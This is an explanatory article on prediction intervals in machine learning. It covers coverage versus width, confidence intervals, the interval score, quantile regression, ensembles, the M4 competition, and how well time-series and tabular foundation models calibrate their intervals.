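# Prediction intervals and interval predictors in machine learning

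## What a prediction interval is and how it differs from a point prediction

A prediction interval is a range that should contain a quantity nobody has observed yet, with a stated probability such as 90%. Statisticians have long drawn such ranges around regression lines, and forecasting competitions on energy demand and retail sales have asked entrants for them. In machine learning, a trained model takes the facts about a case and returns a lower and an upper limit, where most models would return one number. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a doctor who tells a new patient, based on age, family history and symptoms, to expect a fall in blood pressure of 10 to 15 millimetres of mercury. Given only a single figure of 12, the patient would not know whether a fall of 5 should be a surprise.

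### Two functions in place of one

Write x for the facts about a case (the input) and Y for its outcome, a number. A point predictor is a function f that returns one number, f(x), for each input. An interval predictor is a pair of functions, L and U, with L(x) never above U(x); the range from L(x) to U(x) is the prediction interval for that case. (Rosenfeld, Mansour and Yom-Tov (2017), in *Discriminative Learning of Prediction Intervals*, write the pair as a single function with two outputs, which is only a difference of notation.)

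The target coverage, 1 − α, is the share of outcomes that the intervals should contain, and α is the share of misses the user will put up with, so 90% intervals have α = 0.1. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Prediction Intervals for Regression*, turn this into a condition on L and U:

P( L(X) ≤ Y ≤ U(X) ) ≥ 1 − α

The capital X means that the probability is taken over randomly chosen cases as well as over the outcome of each case. The interval's width is U(x) − L(x), in the same units as the outcome, and researchers usually report its average over cases. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning* (Dietterich, 2024) treats the width for a single case as a measure of how uncertain that prediction is, which lets a system decline to predict when the width exceeds some threshold.

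A good point predictor f can be extended to produce intervals. Chen and colleagues describe a variant that keeps f, learns two non-negative functions δ₁ and δ₂, and returns the range from f(x) − δ₁(x) to f(x) + δ₂(x). Here f roughly determines where the range sits. The interval adds δ₁ and δ₂, which describe how far outcomes fall from f(x) on either side and are not determined by f.

*Below-ground Fungal Biodiversity Can be Monitored Using Self-Supervised Learning Satellite Features* (2026) includes both kinds of prediction. Its main predictions are point estimates of how many fungal species live in the soil at a site. In a supplement, the researchers refitted the model to estimate the 5th and 95th percentiles, which gives a 90% interval for every site. The average width was 118 species, but it ranged from about 61 in the quarter of sites with the lowest predicted richness to about 202 in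 the quarter with the highest. The errors also grew between those quarters, from about 7 species to about 72. The point estimates alone don't show this difference in uncertainty. The intervals covered only 85.4% of the held-out observations, short of the 90% target, which is why coverage needs to be measured.

### Intervals for a mean and intervals for the next case

People often confuse prediction intervals with the much better-known confidence intervals. A prediction interval gives a range for one future outcome, while a confidence interval gives a range for a fixed but unknown quantity, typically an average.

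After 100 rolls of a fair die, a 95% confidence interval for the average face value runs from about 3.2 to 3.8, and after 10,000 rolls from about 3.47 to 3.53. It keeps narrowing towards 3.5 with more rolls. A prediction interval for the next roll does not. A 90% prediction interval has to run from 1 to 6, however many rolls have come before, because the range 2 to 6 covers only five of the six faces, or 83%. The confidence interval after 10,000 rolls is a precise estimate of the average, but it cannot contain the next roll because no face has a value between 3.47 and 3.53.

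The same split appears in the textbook formulas. Suppose outcomes have normal noise with known standard deviation σ, and the average comes from n observations. The 90% confidence interval for the mean is the average plus or minus 1.645 × σ/√n. The 90% prediction interval is the average plus or minus 1.645 × σ√(1 + 1/n). The 1/n under the root comes from the error in the estimated mean, which shrinks with more data, while the 1 comes from the noise in the new outcome, which does not depend on n. With σ = 1, going from 100 observations to 10,000 cuts the confidence interval's margin from 0.16 to 0.016, but the prediction interval's margin stays at about 1.65.

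This confusion can mislead people about how well a treatment works. In the first experiment of *How visualizing inferential uncertainty can mislead readers about treatment effects* (2020), participants who saw 95% confidence intervals overestimated a treatment's effect, and were willing to pay more for it, compared with participants who saw 95% prediction intervals. Zhang, Heck and colleagues found in *An illusion of predictability in scientific results* that even experts confuse the precision of an estimate with the variability of individual outcomes.

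A credible interval, the Bayesian counterpart of the confidence interval, contains the unknown quantity with a stated probability, given a prior and the data. A tolerance interval is computed from a sample to contain at least a stated share of the whole population, with a stated level of confidence.

A prediction interval's coverage guarantee holds only on average over the datasets that might have been drawn. *On Prediction and Tolerance Intervals for Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2017) gives the example of a procedure whose interval contains the whole population for half of the possible datasets and 90% of it for the other half. This procedure gives a valid 95% prediction interval, but a user with one of the worse datasets gets only 90% coverage and has no way to tell.

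### Two groups with the same mean

A small artificial example shows exactly how the two kinds of predictor differ. The cases fall into two groups of equal size, and the outcome is normally distributed with mean 0 in both. The standard deviation is 1 in one group and 3 in the other, and the input shows which group a case belongs to.

Point predictors are usually trained on squared error, which leads them to estimate the mean outcome for each input (Romano, Patterson and Candès, 2019, *Conformalized Quantile Regression*). Suppose two groups have normally distributed outcomes with mean 0, and the standard deviation is 1 in the first group and 3 in the second. If the model predicts c for a group with standard deviation σ, its expected squared error is σ² + c², which is smallest at c = 0 for any σ. The best point predictor under squared error therefore returns 0 for both groups, even though outcomes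 beyond ±3 occur about once in 370 cases in the first group and about once in three in the second.

The 90% interval is 0 ± 1.645 in the quiet group, which is 3.29 wide, and 0 ± 4.93 in the noisy group, which is 9.87 wide. These are the ideal intervals, which can be calculated only if the true distribution of outcomes in each group is known. Any real method has to approximate them from data.

A third kind of output, the predictive distribution, assigns probabilities to all the possible outcomes of a case, so it gives both a point prediction and prediction intervals. In the noisy group it is the normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 3, which gives the point prediction (0), the 90% interval, and intervals at every other level, such as ±2.02 for 50%, ±3.84 for 80% and ±5.88 for 95%. An interval alone doesn't determine the distribution. For example, a uniform distribution between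 −5.48 and 5.48 has the same central 90% interval as this normal distribution. If a loss occurs only when the outcome exceeds 6, its probability is about 2.3% under the normal distribution and zero under the uniform one.

This is why Brehmer and Gneiting (2020), in *Scoring Interval Forecasts*, call predictive distributions the gold standard and see intervals as an intermediate step from point forecasts towards them. The reasons for stopping at intervals are mostly practical. In *QuantSightBench*, a benchmark of numerical forecasting by language models, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) argue that intervals make uncertainty explicit and are easier to elicit and evaluate than whole distributions. People also seem to think in ranges ("between 2% and 4%") more readily than in distributions. Both points seem right, but how much they matter depends on what the user will do with the forecast.

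### Covered on average, or covered in each case

Average coverage, which most papers call marginal coverage, is the probability that the interval contains the outcome when both the case and its outcome are random. Conditional coverage is the same probability for cases with one particular input or, more loosely, for cases of one particular kind.

Barber and colleagues return to the doctor example to show how much average and conditional coverage can differ. If the doctor's ranges have 95% average coverage, they are correct for 95% of all patients, but they could still be wrong for every patient under 25. If those patients make up 4% of the clinic's list, 99% coverage among the rest is enough to bring the average to 95%. Conditional coverage rules this out because it requires 95% coverage for every patient given that patient's age, history and symptoms. In the two-group example, the intervals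 of width 3.29 and 9.87 have 90% conditional coverage in each group, and therefore 90% average coverage. A single width for both groups can reach 90% average coverage only by covering the quiet group more than 90% of the time and the noisy group less.

Conditional coverage is more desirable than average coverage but far harder to guarantee, and many methods guarantee only the average. *Fast Conformal Prediction using Conditional Interquantile Intervals* (2026) ranks its aims in an order common in recent work: to guarantee average coverage, then to approximate conditional coverage, then to make the intervals as narrow as possible.

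### Which 90%?

Infinitely many intervals contain 90% of a distribution, so even someone who knows the distribution perfectly has to choose one. For the quiet group, −1.645 to 1.645 contains 90%, and so does −2.33 to 1.34, which leaves 1% below and 9% above. The second interval is wider, at 3.67 compared with 3.29. Brehmer and Gneiting distinguish three rules for choosing an interval.

The equal-tailed interval leaves a probability of α/2 below it and α/2 above it. A quantile is the value below which a given share of a distribution lies, so a 90% equal-tailed interval runs from the 5% quantile to the 95% quantile. The shortest interval is the narrowest one that reaches the target coverage. The modal interval has a width fixed in advance and is placed where it contains as much probability as possible.

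For a symmetric, single-peaked curve such as the normal, the equal-tailed and shortest intervals are the same, so people often treat them as one thing. They differ when outcomes are skewed. Suppose that waiting times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 minutes, so short waits are the most likely and a few are very long. The 90% equal-tailed interval runs from about 0.5 to 30 minutes. The shortest 90% interval runs from 0 to 23 minutes, and is more than six minutes narrower because it leaves out only the longest waits. The modal interval of width 20 minutes runs from 0 to 20 and contains 86% of waits. With a width of 23 minutes, it would match the shortest 90% interval. A traveller might not want the shortest interval, because it leaves out the long waits that make people miss trains.

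When outcomes are discrete, even a perfect forecaster's intervals can cover more than the target. For example, no range of faces on a fair die has a probability of exactly 90%, so the narrowest interval that reaches 90% is 1 to 6, which covers 100%.

### Why neither coverage nor width is enough

An interval predictor that always returns the whole number line has 100% coverage but is useless. Qin and Andriushchenko make this point about their benchmark. Rosenfeld and colleagues make it about training, where a learner that minimises the share of misses with no limit on width can widen its intervals until it has none.

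Judging interval predictors by width alone favors intervals of width zero. These are point predictions, and for a continuous outcome they cover 0% of cases.

Requiring coverage of exactly 90% does not rule out uninformative intervals. A predictor could return the whole number line for nine cases in ten, chosen at random, and a single point for the tenth. Its coverage would be 90% on average and within every group of patients, but its intervals would not depend on any information about the patients. Intervals therefore have to be judged on both coverage and width.

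The standard way to combine them in one number is the interval score, also known as the Winkler score after the statistician who proposed it in 1972. For an interval from L to U and an outcome y, it is

- U − L, if y falls inside;
- U − L + (2/α) × (L − y), if y falls below L;
- U − L + (2/α) × (y − U), if y falls above U.

Lower scores are better. For a 90% interval, α is 0.1 and the penalty factor 2/α is 20. If the interval is [2, 5] and the outcome is 7, the width is 3 and the outcome lies 2 beyond the upper limit, so the score is 3 + 20 × 2 = 43. If the outcome had been 4, the score would have been 3. The interval [2, 7] would have scored 5 in either case. The whole number line scores infinity, and a zero-width interval scores twenty times its error. The factor 2/α is the value at which the equal-tailed interval minimizes the expected score.

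Coverage and the interval score can rank models differently. *Fabric retrofit scenario analysis under uncertainty for an urban housing stock* (2026) compares six families of models for predicting the energy ratings of dwellings. On one of the two ratings, a random forest (an average of many decision trees) covered more outcomes than CatBoost, which builds trees in sequence to correct earlier errors. But the forest's 90% intervals were wider, averaging 20.82 points against CatBoost's 17.45, and its interval score was worse, 30.18 against 26.50. Under the score's weighting, the added width outweighed the extra coverage. Because no single measure is complete, it is good practice to report coverage, width and interval score together, as in *Know When the Equation Is Wrong* (2026), a study of formulas that language models help to fit to data.

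### Where intervals should come from

Researchers agree on most of these definitions but disagree about how to produce the intervals. Some think a modeller should estimate the predictive distribution and read the interval off it. Others think estimating the distribution is unnecessary and a model should learn L and U directly by balancing coverage against width. *Selective Prediction Intervals* (2026) traces this second approach, for neural networks, to a 2010 method named LUBE. Quantile regression falls between the two, since it estimates only the two quantiles that an equal-tailed interval needs. A third group thinks how the initial interval is produced matters less, because held-out data can correct it afterwards. Conformal prediction, the main family of such methods, can be applied to any of the other approaches and guarantees average coverage. The newest approach is to prompt a language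 model to state its 90% interval in plain words.

These camps disagree most sharply about average coverage. Barber and colleagues think it is insufficient for practice, because accurate forecasts for other patients don't help a patient whose own forecast is wrong. Rosenfeld and colleagues reply, in effect, that if a predictor must have full coverage on every input, the hardest cases determine the result, and that a predictor allowed to miss a few of them can be more accurate overall or narrower on average. More technical disputes concern whether the shortest interval is a sensible target if no score can reward a forecaster for reporting it, and whether learning two limits is a harder statistical problem than learning one number. A practical question is whether users make better decisions with a range and a percentage than with a single number.

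## The view that intervals should be read off an estimated distribution

The oldest way to produce a prediction interval is to estimate the distribution of the outcome for a given case and leave a probability of α/2 in each tail. Statisticians who defend this method treat the interval as a summary of the distribution, like the median.

In 2007, Tilmann Gneiting, Fadoua Balabdaoui and Adrian Raftery gave the standard statement of the aim, which is to make predictive distributions as sharp as possible, subject to calibration. A forecaster is calibrated when stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that outcomes fall below the stated 5% quantile 5% of the time, below the stated median half of the time, and so on at every level. Sharpness is how concentrated the distributions are, and it depends only on the forecasts. Calibration isn't enough by itself because, as Adler, Chang and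 colleagues point out in *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a model could ignore its input, always predict the overall distribution of outcomes, and still be calibrated. In the two-group example, that model would return ±3.85 for everybody, which covers 90% of cases with a width of 7.7, while the ideal intervals have an average width of 6.58.

Probably the best practical argument for this view is consistency. When intervals come from a single distribution, the 50% interval always lies inside the 90% one, because both come from the same rising curve of cumulative probabilities. A user who later wants a 99% interval instead of a 90% one, or the shortest interval instead of the equal-tailed one, can compute it from the same distribution. If the model had learned only the two limits of a 90% interval, the user would have to train a new one.

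Bayesian statisticians reach the same place from probability theory. They put a prior distribution on the unknown parameters θ, update it on the data D, and average the model's forecasts over the parameter values that remain plausible:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

An interval from this predictive distribution reflects both the noise in the outcome and the uncertainty about θ. If θ came from the prior and the data came from the model, 90% intervals would contain the outcome exactly 90% of the time on average, at any sample size. Most of the disagreement between supporters and critics of this view is about those two assumptions.

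### The interval around a regression line

Linear regression is the clearest case because every step is exact. Suppose outcomes follow Y = a + bx + ε, where the noise ε is normal and independent across cases, with constant variance σ². From n past cases, least squares gives estimates â and b̂, and the spread of the residuals gives s, an estimate of σ.

The forecast for a new case with input x₀ is â + b̂x₀. Its error has two parts, the noise in the new outcome and the error in the fitted line at x₀. They are independent, because the new case played no part in the fit, so their variances add up. The 1 − α prediction interval is

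â + b̂x₀ ± t × s × √( 1 + 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² )

where x̄ is the mean of the past inputs and t is the 1 − α/2 quantile of Student's t distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom. (It is a little larger than the normal value, 1.645 for a 90% interval, because s is only an estimate.) The 1 and the 1/n stand for noise and estimation error, as in the formula for an average. The last term is new and comes from uncertainty about the slope, which matters more the further x₀ lies from the inputs seen so far.

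Suppose there are 30 past cases, their inputs have mean 50 and standard deviation 10, and s is 5. At x₀ = 50 the 90% interval is the forecast ± 8.65, and uncertainty about the coefficients accounts for 3% of the variance. At x₀ = 80 the margin is 9.82, and that uncertainty accounts for 25%. With 300 cases spread in the same way, the margin at 80 falls to 8.39. It can't fall much further, since noise alone gives a margin of 8.22.

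If the assumptions hold, these intervals cover exactly 90% of new outcomes at every x₀, even in small samples, when coverage is averaged over possible datasets. Few other methods have this guarantee. But coverage can be far from 90% when the assumptions fail. In the two-group example, a regression with one common variance would estimate it as 5, the average of 1 and 9, which gives a standard deviation of 2.24 and an interval of ±3.68 for everyone. That interval covers nearly 100% of the quiet group and 78% of the noisy one.

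### A variance for every input

The obvious repair is to let the variance depend on the input. A mean–variance model has two outputs, μ(x) and σ²(x), and training minimises the negative log-likelihood of a normal distribution, which up to a constant is

½ log σ²(x) + (y − μ(x))² / (2σ²(x))

The first term of the loss increases with the predicted variance, and the second penalizes a small variance when the error is large. For cases that share one input, if v is the predicted variance and S is the expected squared error of the predicted mean, the derivative of the expected loss with respect to v is 1/(2v) − S/(2v²), which is zero at v = S. So the model learns to predict its own expected squared error, even though the training data contain no variances. In the two-group example, it would learn variances of 1 and 9, and its intervals would have the ideal widths of 3.29 and 9.87.

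But training measures S on cases the model has already fitted. In a linear regression with 10 coefficients and 30 cases, the average squared residual on the training data is only about (1 − 10/30)σ², or 0.67σ², because the coefficients have partly fitted the noise. The average squared error on fresh outcomes at the same inputs is about (1 + 10/30)σ², or 1.33σ². Maximum likelihood therefore gives a variance half as large as it should be, and the nominal 90% intervals cover only about 75% of fresh outcomes.

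The textbook formula corrects one error by dividing the squared residuals by n − 10 instead of n, and the other by adding terms under the square root. There is no equally reliable correction for a neural network with more weights than cases. One approximation is the delta method, which treats the network as linear near its fitted weights.

### Adding the disagreement between models

Researchers usually split uncertainty into aleatoric uncertainty, which is noise in the outcomes, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited knowledge. *Benchmarking Machine Learning Uncertainty Quantification Methodologies for Predicting Turbine Gas Temperature Degradation* (Barry-Straume, Son and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from aircraft engines. Sensor noise in the temperature readings is aleatoric, while an incomplete understanding of how turbine blades degrade is epistemic and could be reduced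 with more engine data or better modelling.

A mean–variance model estimates only the noise. One way to add the rest is to train several models and look at how far they disagree. If each model returns a mean and a variance, an equal mixture of their distributions has

total variance = average of the variances + variance of the means

Suppose five models predict means of 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12, each with a noise variance of 4. The variance of the means is 2, so the total variance is 6. A normal distribution with that variance gives a 90% interval of 10 ± 4.03, compared with 10 ± 3.29 from the noise alone.

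The methods differ mainly in how they get models to make different forecasts. *Distribution-Aware Conformal Prediction* (Schweizer, Kuhn and colleagues, 2026) describes three common ones. Bootstrap ensembles train copies of a model on random resamples of the data. Deep ensembles train the same network several times from different random starting weights. Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network and switches off a random selection of its units for each forecast, so that repeated forecasts differ. Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani showed in 2016 that this amounts to approximate Bayesian inference. Ensembles tend to be better calibrated than dropout but need more computing and memory.

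All three capture mainly epistemic uncertainty, as Schweizer and colleagues note, so they largely miss the noise in the outcomes themselves. If the five models above returned only their means, the spread between them would give an interval of 10 ± 2.33. With a true error variance of 6, that interval would cover 66% of outcomes. More data would reduce the coverage further, because the models would come to agree and the interval would shrink towards a point while the noise stayed the same. Using the spread as a prediction interval repeats the confusion between confidence and prediction intervals, though the mistake is harder to spot here.

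The models may instead agree too much. Five straight lines fitted to a curved relationship will lie close together and all miss the curve. The Bayesian integral has the same limitation, because it averages only over models that the prior gives some weight.

### Two quantiles and no distribution

Quantile regression, which Roger Koenker and Gilbert Bassett introduced in 1978, drops most of these assumptions. It doesn't ask for the shape of the distribution, only for the two points where a 90% equal-tailed interval begins and ends. The trick is to train on a tilted version of absolute error, the pinball loss. For a quantile level τ, a forecast q and an outcome y, the loss is

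- τ × (y − q), if y is at or above q;
- (1 − τ) × (q − y), if y is below q.

At τ = 0.95, a forecast that is too low costs 19 times as much per unit as one that is too high, which pushes the forecast up. To see where it stops, let F(q) be the probability that the outcome falls below q, and raise q by a small amount d. Outcomes above q, with probability 1 − F(q), now cost τd less. Outcomes below q, with probability F(q), cost (1 − τ)d more. The change in the expected loss is

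d × [ (1 − τ)F(q) − τ(1 − F(q)) ] = d × [ F(q) − τ ]

The derivative of the expected loss is negative when F(q) is below τ and positive when F(q) is above it. The expected loss is therefore smallest at the q where F(q) = τ, which is by definition the τ quantile.

The waiting times from the previous section, exponential with a mean of 10 minutes, illustrate the derivation. At a forecast of 20 minutes, F(q) is 0.865, so raising the forecast lowers the expected 95% pinball loss at a rate of 0.085 per minute. At 30 minutes, F(q) is 0.950 and the expected loss is at its minimum. The same argument at τ = 0.05 gives 0.5 minutes for the lower limit. The derivation does not depend on the distribution being exponential. A model with two outputs can learn both limits at once by minimising the sum of the two pinball losses, which is the interval score multiplied by α/2.

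Dropping the assumptions requires more data. With 100 cases from the quiet group, quantile regression estimates the 95% quantile with a standard error of about 0.21. A forecaster who correctly assumes normal noise, and estimates only a mean and a standard deviation, gets a standard error of about 0.15, so quantile regression needs nearly twice as many cases for the same precision. But if the noise isn't normal, the normal limit may be wrong however many cases there are. Which risk is worse depends on the data.

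Quantile regression also lacks the consistency that a single distribution provides. The pinball loss does not tie one quantile to another, so the estimates can cross. For example, if separate linear fits give a lower limit of 4 + 0.8x and an upper limit of 10 + 0.5x, the lower limit exceeds the upper limit when x is above 20. Crossing is most likely where data are sparse.

Modellers can prevent crossing by having the model output one limit and a non-negative distance to the other. They can also sort the outputs afterwards (rearrangement), as *FETS Benchmark* (2026), a comparison of energy forecasting models, does when correcting its quantile forecasts. Sorting restores the order but doesn't fix the poor fit that made the lines cross.

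### The objection that intervals come out too narrow

Critics of this approach say that an interval is only as good as the distribution behind it, and that errors in the distribution tend to make the interval too narrow. One reason is that a fitted model looks more accurate on old data than it will be on new data, as in the regression with 10 coefficients and 30 cases. Modellers add to the problem by choosing one model out of many because it fitted well, then computing the interval without accounting for that choice. Schweizer and colleagues say that intervals from the quantiles of such predictive distributions often miss their stated coverage.

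A wrong mean function also harms prediction intervals, though less than people might expect. *Can Tabular Foundation Models Amortize Statistical Inference?* (2026) traces the low coverage of some standard intervals for the regression function to linear models fitted to nonlinear relationships. The estimates are biased, and the intervals don't reflect the bias. For a prediction interval, a biased fit also makes the residuals larger, which increases s and widens the interval. This keeps average coverage roughly right as long as new cases come from the same population as the old ones, but there is no such protection when they don't.

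Time-series forecasting is the standard example, because new cases always come later than the old ones. *Confidence intervals. An empirical investigation of the series in the M-competition* examined the 1,001 series from the first M competition, an open forecasting contest held in 1982. It found that the share of observations outside the intervals was close to the theoretical share when the models were fitted, but much higher for actual forecasts in the great majority of series, forecast horizons and methods.

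### The M4 competition

The fourth contest, M4, was much larger. It had 100,000 series, of which 48,000 were monthly, 24,000 quarterly, 23,000 yearly, and 5,000 weekly, daily or hourly. Entrants had to forecast between 6 and 48 steps ahead, depending on the frequency, and the organisers also asked for 95% prediction intervals. They held back the true outcomes until the end, releasing them in July 2018.

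The M4 competition used the interval score, divided by the typical seasonal change in the series so that series on different scales could count equally (Castle, Doornik and Hendry, 2019, *Some forecasting principles from the M4 competition*). For 95% intervals, the penalty factor 2/α is 40. The organisers also published how far each method's coverage was from 95%, according to the Makridakis Open Forecasting Center's *M4 competition* page.

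*The M4 Competition*, the organisers' own account, reports that the two most accurate methods for point forecasts also specified the 95% intervals correctly. The University of Nicosia's *The M Competitions and their far reaching contributions* adds that these were the first methods the organisers knew of to do so, "rather than underestimating the uncertainty considerably". This result came after more than three decades of such contests and weakens the case for the older methods.

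Jurgen Doornik, Jennifer Castle and David Hendry based their M4 entry on simple autoregressive models, in which each value depends on the one before through a coefficient ρ. In *Card forecasts for M4* (2020), they report that for yearly series the standard textbook intervals were too wide one year ahead and too narrow six years ahead.

In the standard formula, the error h years ahead is a sum of h independent shocks, each fading by a factor of ρ per year. Its standard deviation is proportional to √(1 + ρ² + ρ⁴ + …), with h terms. The three found that coverage improved when the width grew in proportion to 1 + ρ + ρ² + … instead. With ρ = 0.9, the highest value they allowed, the standard interval is 1.9 times as wide six years ahead as one year ahead, and theirs is 4.7 times as wide. Their formula adds the shocks' standard deviations instead of their variances, which would be correct if the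 shocks all pushed the same way. So the data behaved more as if errors accumulated than as if they partly cancelled. That fits Castle and colleagues' general view that breaks and drifting trends are normal in economic data and that theory assuming stable conditions is of little use.

They then rescaled the intervals on held-back data, with a separate factor for each frequency, ranging from 0.7 for weekly series to 1.9 for yearly ones. They submitted 90% intervals to a contest that asked for 95%, because the 90% version had a slightly better interval score in their trials on yearly data. After submitting, they found that this didn't hold at the other frequencies, but the entry still did well on intervals.

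### The reply from better and combined models

Defenders of estimated distributions can cite the M4 result against the objection that models are wrong and neglect their own uncertainty, because the two methods that got the intervals right were also the two that forecast best. *The M4 Competition* describes the winner as a hybrid of statistical and machine-learning features. By sMAPE, a kind of average percentage error, it was close to 10% more accurate than the benchmark that averaged simple methods. The runner-up combined seven statistical methods with one machine-learning method, and a learning algorithm chose the weights. Of the 17 most accurate methods, 12 were combinations.

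Other M4 work also supports combining models. Petropoulos and Svetunkov, in *A Simple Combination of Univariate Models*, entered the median of several simple models. *The uncertainty estimation of feature-based forecast combinations* (2019) uses each series' features to choose a subset of models and their weights. On the M4 data it beat a wide range of benchmark models on both point forecasts and prediction intervals. As explained above, combining works because disagreement between models gives information about model uncertainty that no single model's variance contains. Averaging also reduces the damage when one model is badly wrong.

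This result is limited evidence, though. Two of the many methods in the contest met the target, and they did so on average over 100,000 series, 95% of which were yearly, quarterly or monthly. Their intervals could still have been too wide on some series and too narrow on others.

### Time-series foundation models

The newest evidence comes from foundation models, large networks that developers pretrain on big collections of data and users apply to new datasets without further fitting. Their training data covers a huge variety of series and of ways in which forecasts go wrong, and they can't easily overfit a series they weren't trained on.

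*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) sorts these models by how they produce intervals. Some output the parameters of a named distribution, such as a mixture of Student's t distributions, and are trained by maximum likelihood, like a mean–variance network. Others divide the range of outcomes into bins and output a probability for each. Many recent ones output a fixed set of quantiles and are trained on the pinball loss. A last group randomly generates many possible future trajectories, and the user takes quantiles of the sample.

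In 2025, Adler and colleagues tested five models with quantile outputs on data that included online reviews, glucose readings, crime reports and patents. They measured calibration error as the average absolute gap between each of nine quantile levels, from 10% to 90%, and the share of outcomes that fell below the predicted quantile. The foundation models' error was near or below 5 percentage points on every dataset except patents, where every method did badly. Two models fitted to each dataset, the classical ARIMA model and the neural network N-BEATS, generally did worse. The foundation models were not systematically too confident or too cautious. When Adler and colleagues trained both quantile and full-distribution output layers on the same networks, the choice made little difference to calibration.

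The 2026 benchmark is larger, with 14 models and 55 dataset configurations, and its results are less favorable. The table shows eight of the models. The first error column gives the calibration error pooled over all forecast distances, and the second gives the average of the errors computed separately at each distance.

| Model | Source of the interval | Pooled error (points) | Error by distance (points) |
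|---|---|---|---|
| Moirai-Large | mixture of named distributions | 4.8 | 7.8 |
| TiRex | quantiles | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| Chronos-Bolt-Base | quantiles | 5.1 | 8.0 |
| TabPFN-TS | bins | 6.3 | 8.7 |
| Chronos-2 | quantiles | 6.4 | 9.2 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | quantiles | 7.4 | 10.1 |
| Chronos-T5-Base | bins, by sampling | 10.2 | 12.4 |
| Sundial-Base | sampled futures | 14.7 | 16.8 |

The best models that output a full distribution and the best that output quantiles are about equally well calibrated, in line with what Adler and colleagues found. Chronos-2 is worse calibrated than its predecessor, Chronos-Bolt, so newer models aren't reliably better. Sundial's 80% intervals cover only 40% of outcomes. Even a model that is decently calibrated on average can have bad intervals on a particular dataset. On one set of daily traffic data, the 90% intervals of Chronos-2 covered 77% of outcomes. To reach 91%,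 the researchers had to replace the model's 5% and 95% quantiles with its 2.1% and 97.5% quantiles, and they needed earlier outcomes from the same data to find the right replacements.

Pooling also hides errors that cancel out. On hourly traffic speeds, the Moirai-Small model has a pooled coverage error of only 0.8 points, but its coverage is too high at some hours of the day and too low at others, by up to 38 points. These errors matter to anyone who needs an interval for a particular hour.

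*$t_0$* (2026) reports one of the better results, a model whose two intervals fell short of their stated coverage by only 1.6 and 2.2 points over 97 forecasting tasks. Outcomes fell below its median 50.0% of the time, and coverage at each of eleven quantile levels was within 1.4 points of the stated level. Checking each level separately is useful because an interval can reach its target coverage while both of its limits are too high.

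### Tabular foundation models

The best-known foundation model for tabular data is TabPFN. Its developers trained it on many synthetic datasets, so when a user gives it a table of past cases and one new case, it immediately returns a predictive distribution. This approximates the Bayesian integral, with the synthetic datasets as the prior. *TabPFN* (2025) found that its 95% intervals covered 95.2% on average over five real datasets, with some variation between datasets. *Conformal Prediction and Conditional Coverage for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) found lower coverage in nine examples, where TabPFN's own 95% regions covered between 88.2% and 94.5%. These regions contain only the outcomes with the highest predicted density, which makes them as small as possible but perhaps more sensitive to errors in the estimated distribution.

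The broadest comparison, *TabReliBench* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026), uses 81 regression datasets with five random splits of each. The 90% intervals from seven tabular foundation models generally had coverage close to 90% without any adjustment on held-out data. The models were also better calibrated than the conventional methods, and their intervals were narrow.

The conventional methods failed in different ways. BART, a Bayesian method that adds up many small decision trees, was too cautious, with much wider intervals that covered too many outcomes. RealMLP, a neural network trained on the pinball loss at 199 quantile levels, covered too few. XGBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees, was trained with the same loss and levels but did far worse. Its intervals were the widest of all, yet their coverage was still far below 90%. One measure of calibration is the largest gap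 between stated and observed cumulative probability anywhere in the distribution. The median gap was about 0.05 for the foundation models, 0.09 for BART and RealMLP, and 0.35 for XGBoost, or 0.19 after tuning.

*FETS Benchmark* found the same weakness in energy forecasting. The 80% intervals from its XGBoost quantile models fell short of their target coverage by a median of 49 percentage points, and those from its random forests by 79, leaving coverage of about 31% and 1%. The benchmark attributes this to calibration rather than to any limitation of the tree models themselves, and it corrected the intervals with conformalized quantile regression, which shifts the estimated quantiles using held-out data. The true quantile minimizes the expected pinball loss, which is the average loss over unlimited data, but this does not guarantee that a particular model will get close to that quantile after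 a given amount of training.

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether averaging more copies of a foundation model's forecasts helps. Going from 1 copy to 32 improved a score of the whole distribution for all seven models but narrowed the calibration gap for only three. For several models, coverage moved closer to 90% only as the intervals grew wider.

Accuracy is also a poor guide to coverage. Across the 81 datasets, point predictions were more accurate when the inputs were strongly related to the outcome, while coverage errors depended mostly on the number of training cases and the number of cases per input variable. A model trained on a small table with many columns could therefore predict well but have intervals that miss too often, and a team would have to measure coverage directly to find out.

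## The view that intervals should be learned directly

Users judge intervals by coverage and width, so a modeller could train directly on those two quantities without estimating a distribution. Supporters of this approach see estimating the distribution as an unnecessary step. Pouplin, Jeffares and colleagues (2024), in *Relaxed Quantile Regression*, cite the advice of Vladimir Vapnik, a founder of statistical learning theory: "do not solve a more general problem as an intermediate step".

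*High-Quality Prediction Intervals for Deep Learning* (Pearce, Zaki et al., 2018) gives the example of a machine that a model predicts will fail in 60 days. A maintenance team can't schedule a repair from that figure alone, but it can from a 99% interval of 45 to 65 days. The team needs only the two endpoints, not the rest of the distribution.

Quantile regression already avoids estimating a full distribution, but the modeller has to choose the two quantiles in advance. For the exponential waiting times, the shortest 90% interval runs from the 0% quantile to the 90% quantile, and a modeller would have little reason to choose those two without knowing that short waits are the most common. A learner that can place both limits freely could find this interval from the data.

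### Minimum width subject to coverage

Chen and colleagues state the problem as a constrained optimisation. Among all pairs of functions L and U in some class, such as regression trees or neural networks of a given size, find the pair that solves

minimise E[ U(X) − L(X) ] subject to P( L(X) ≤ Y ≤ U(X) ) ≥ 1 − α

In practice the learner replaces the expectation with the average width over the training cases, and the probability with the share of training outcomes that fall inside their intervals. *Tight Prediction Intervals Using Expanded Interval Minimization* (2018) sets the same goal.

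The solution differs from a 90% interval for every case. Widening an interval adds the most coverage where outcomes are densest, so at the optimum the density of outcomes must be the same at the limits of every group's interval. In the two-group example, the intervals are ±2.04 for the quiet group and ±4.22 for the noisy one. Their average width is 6.27, compared with 6.58 for intervals that cover 90% of each group, but they cover 96% of the quiet group and 84% of the noisy one.

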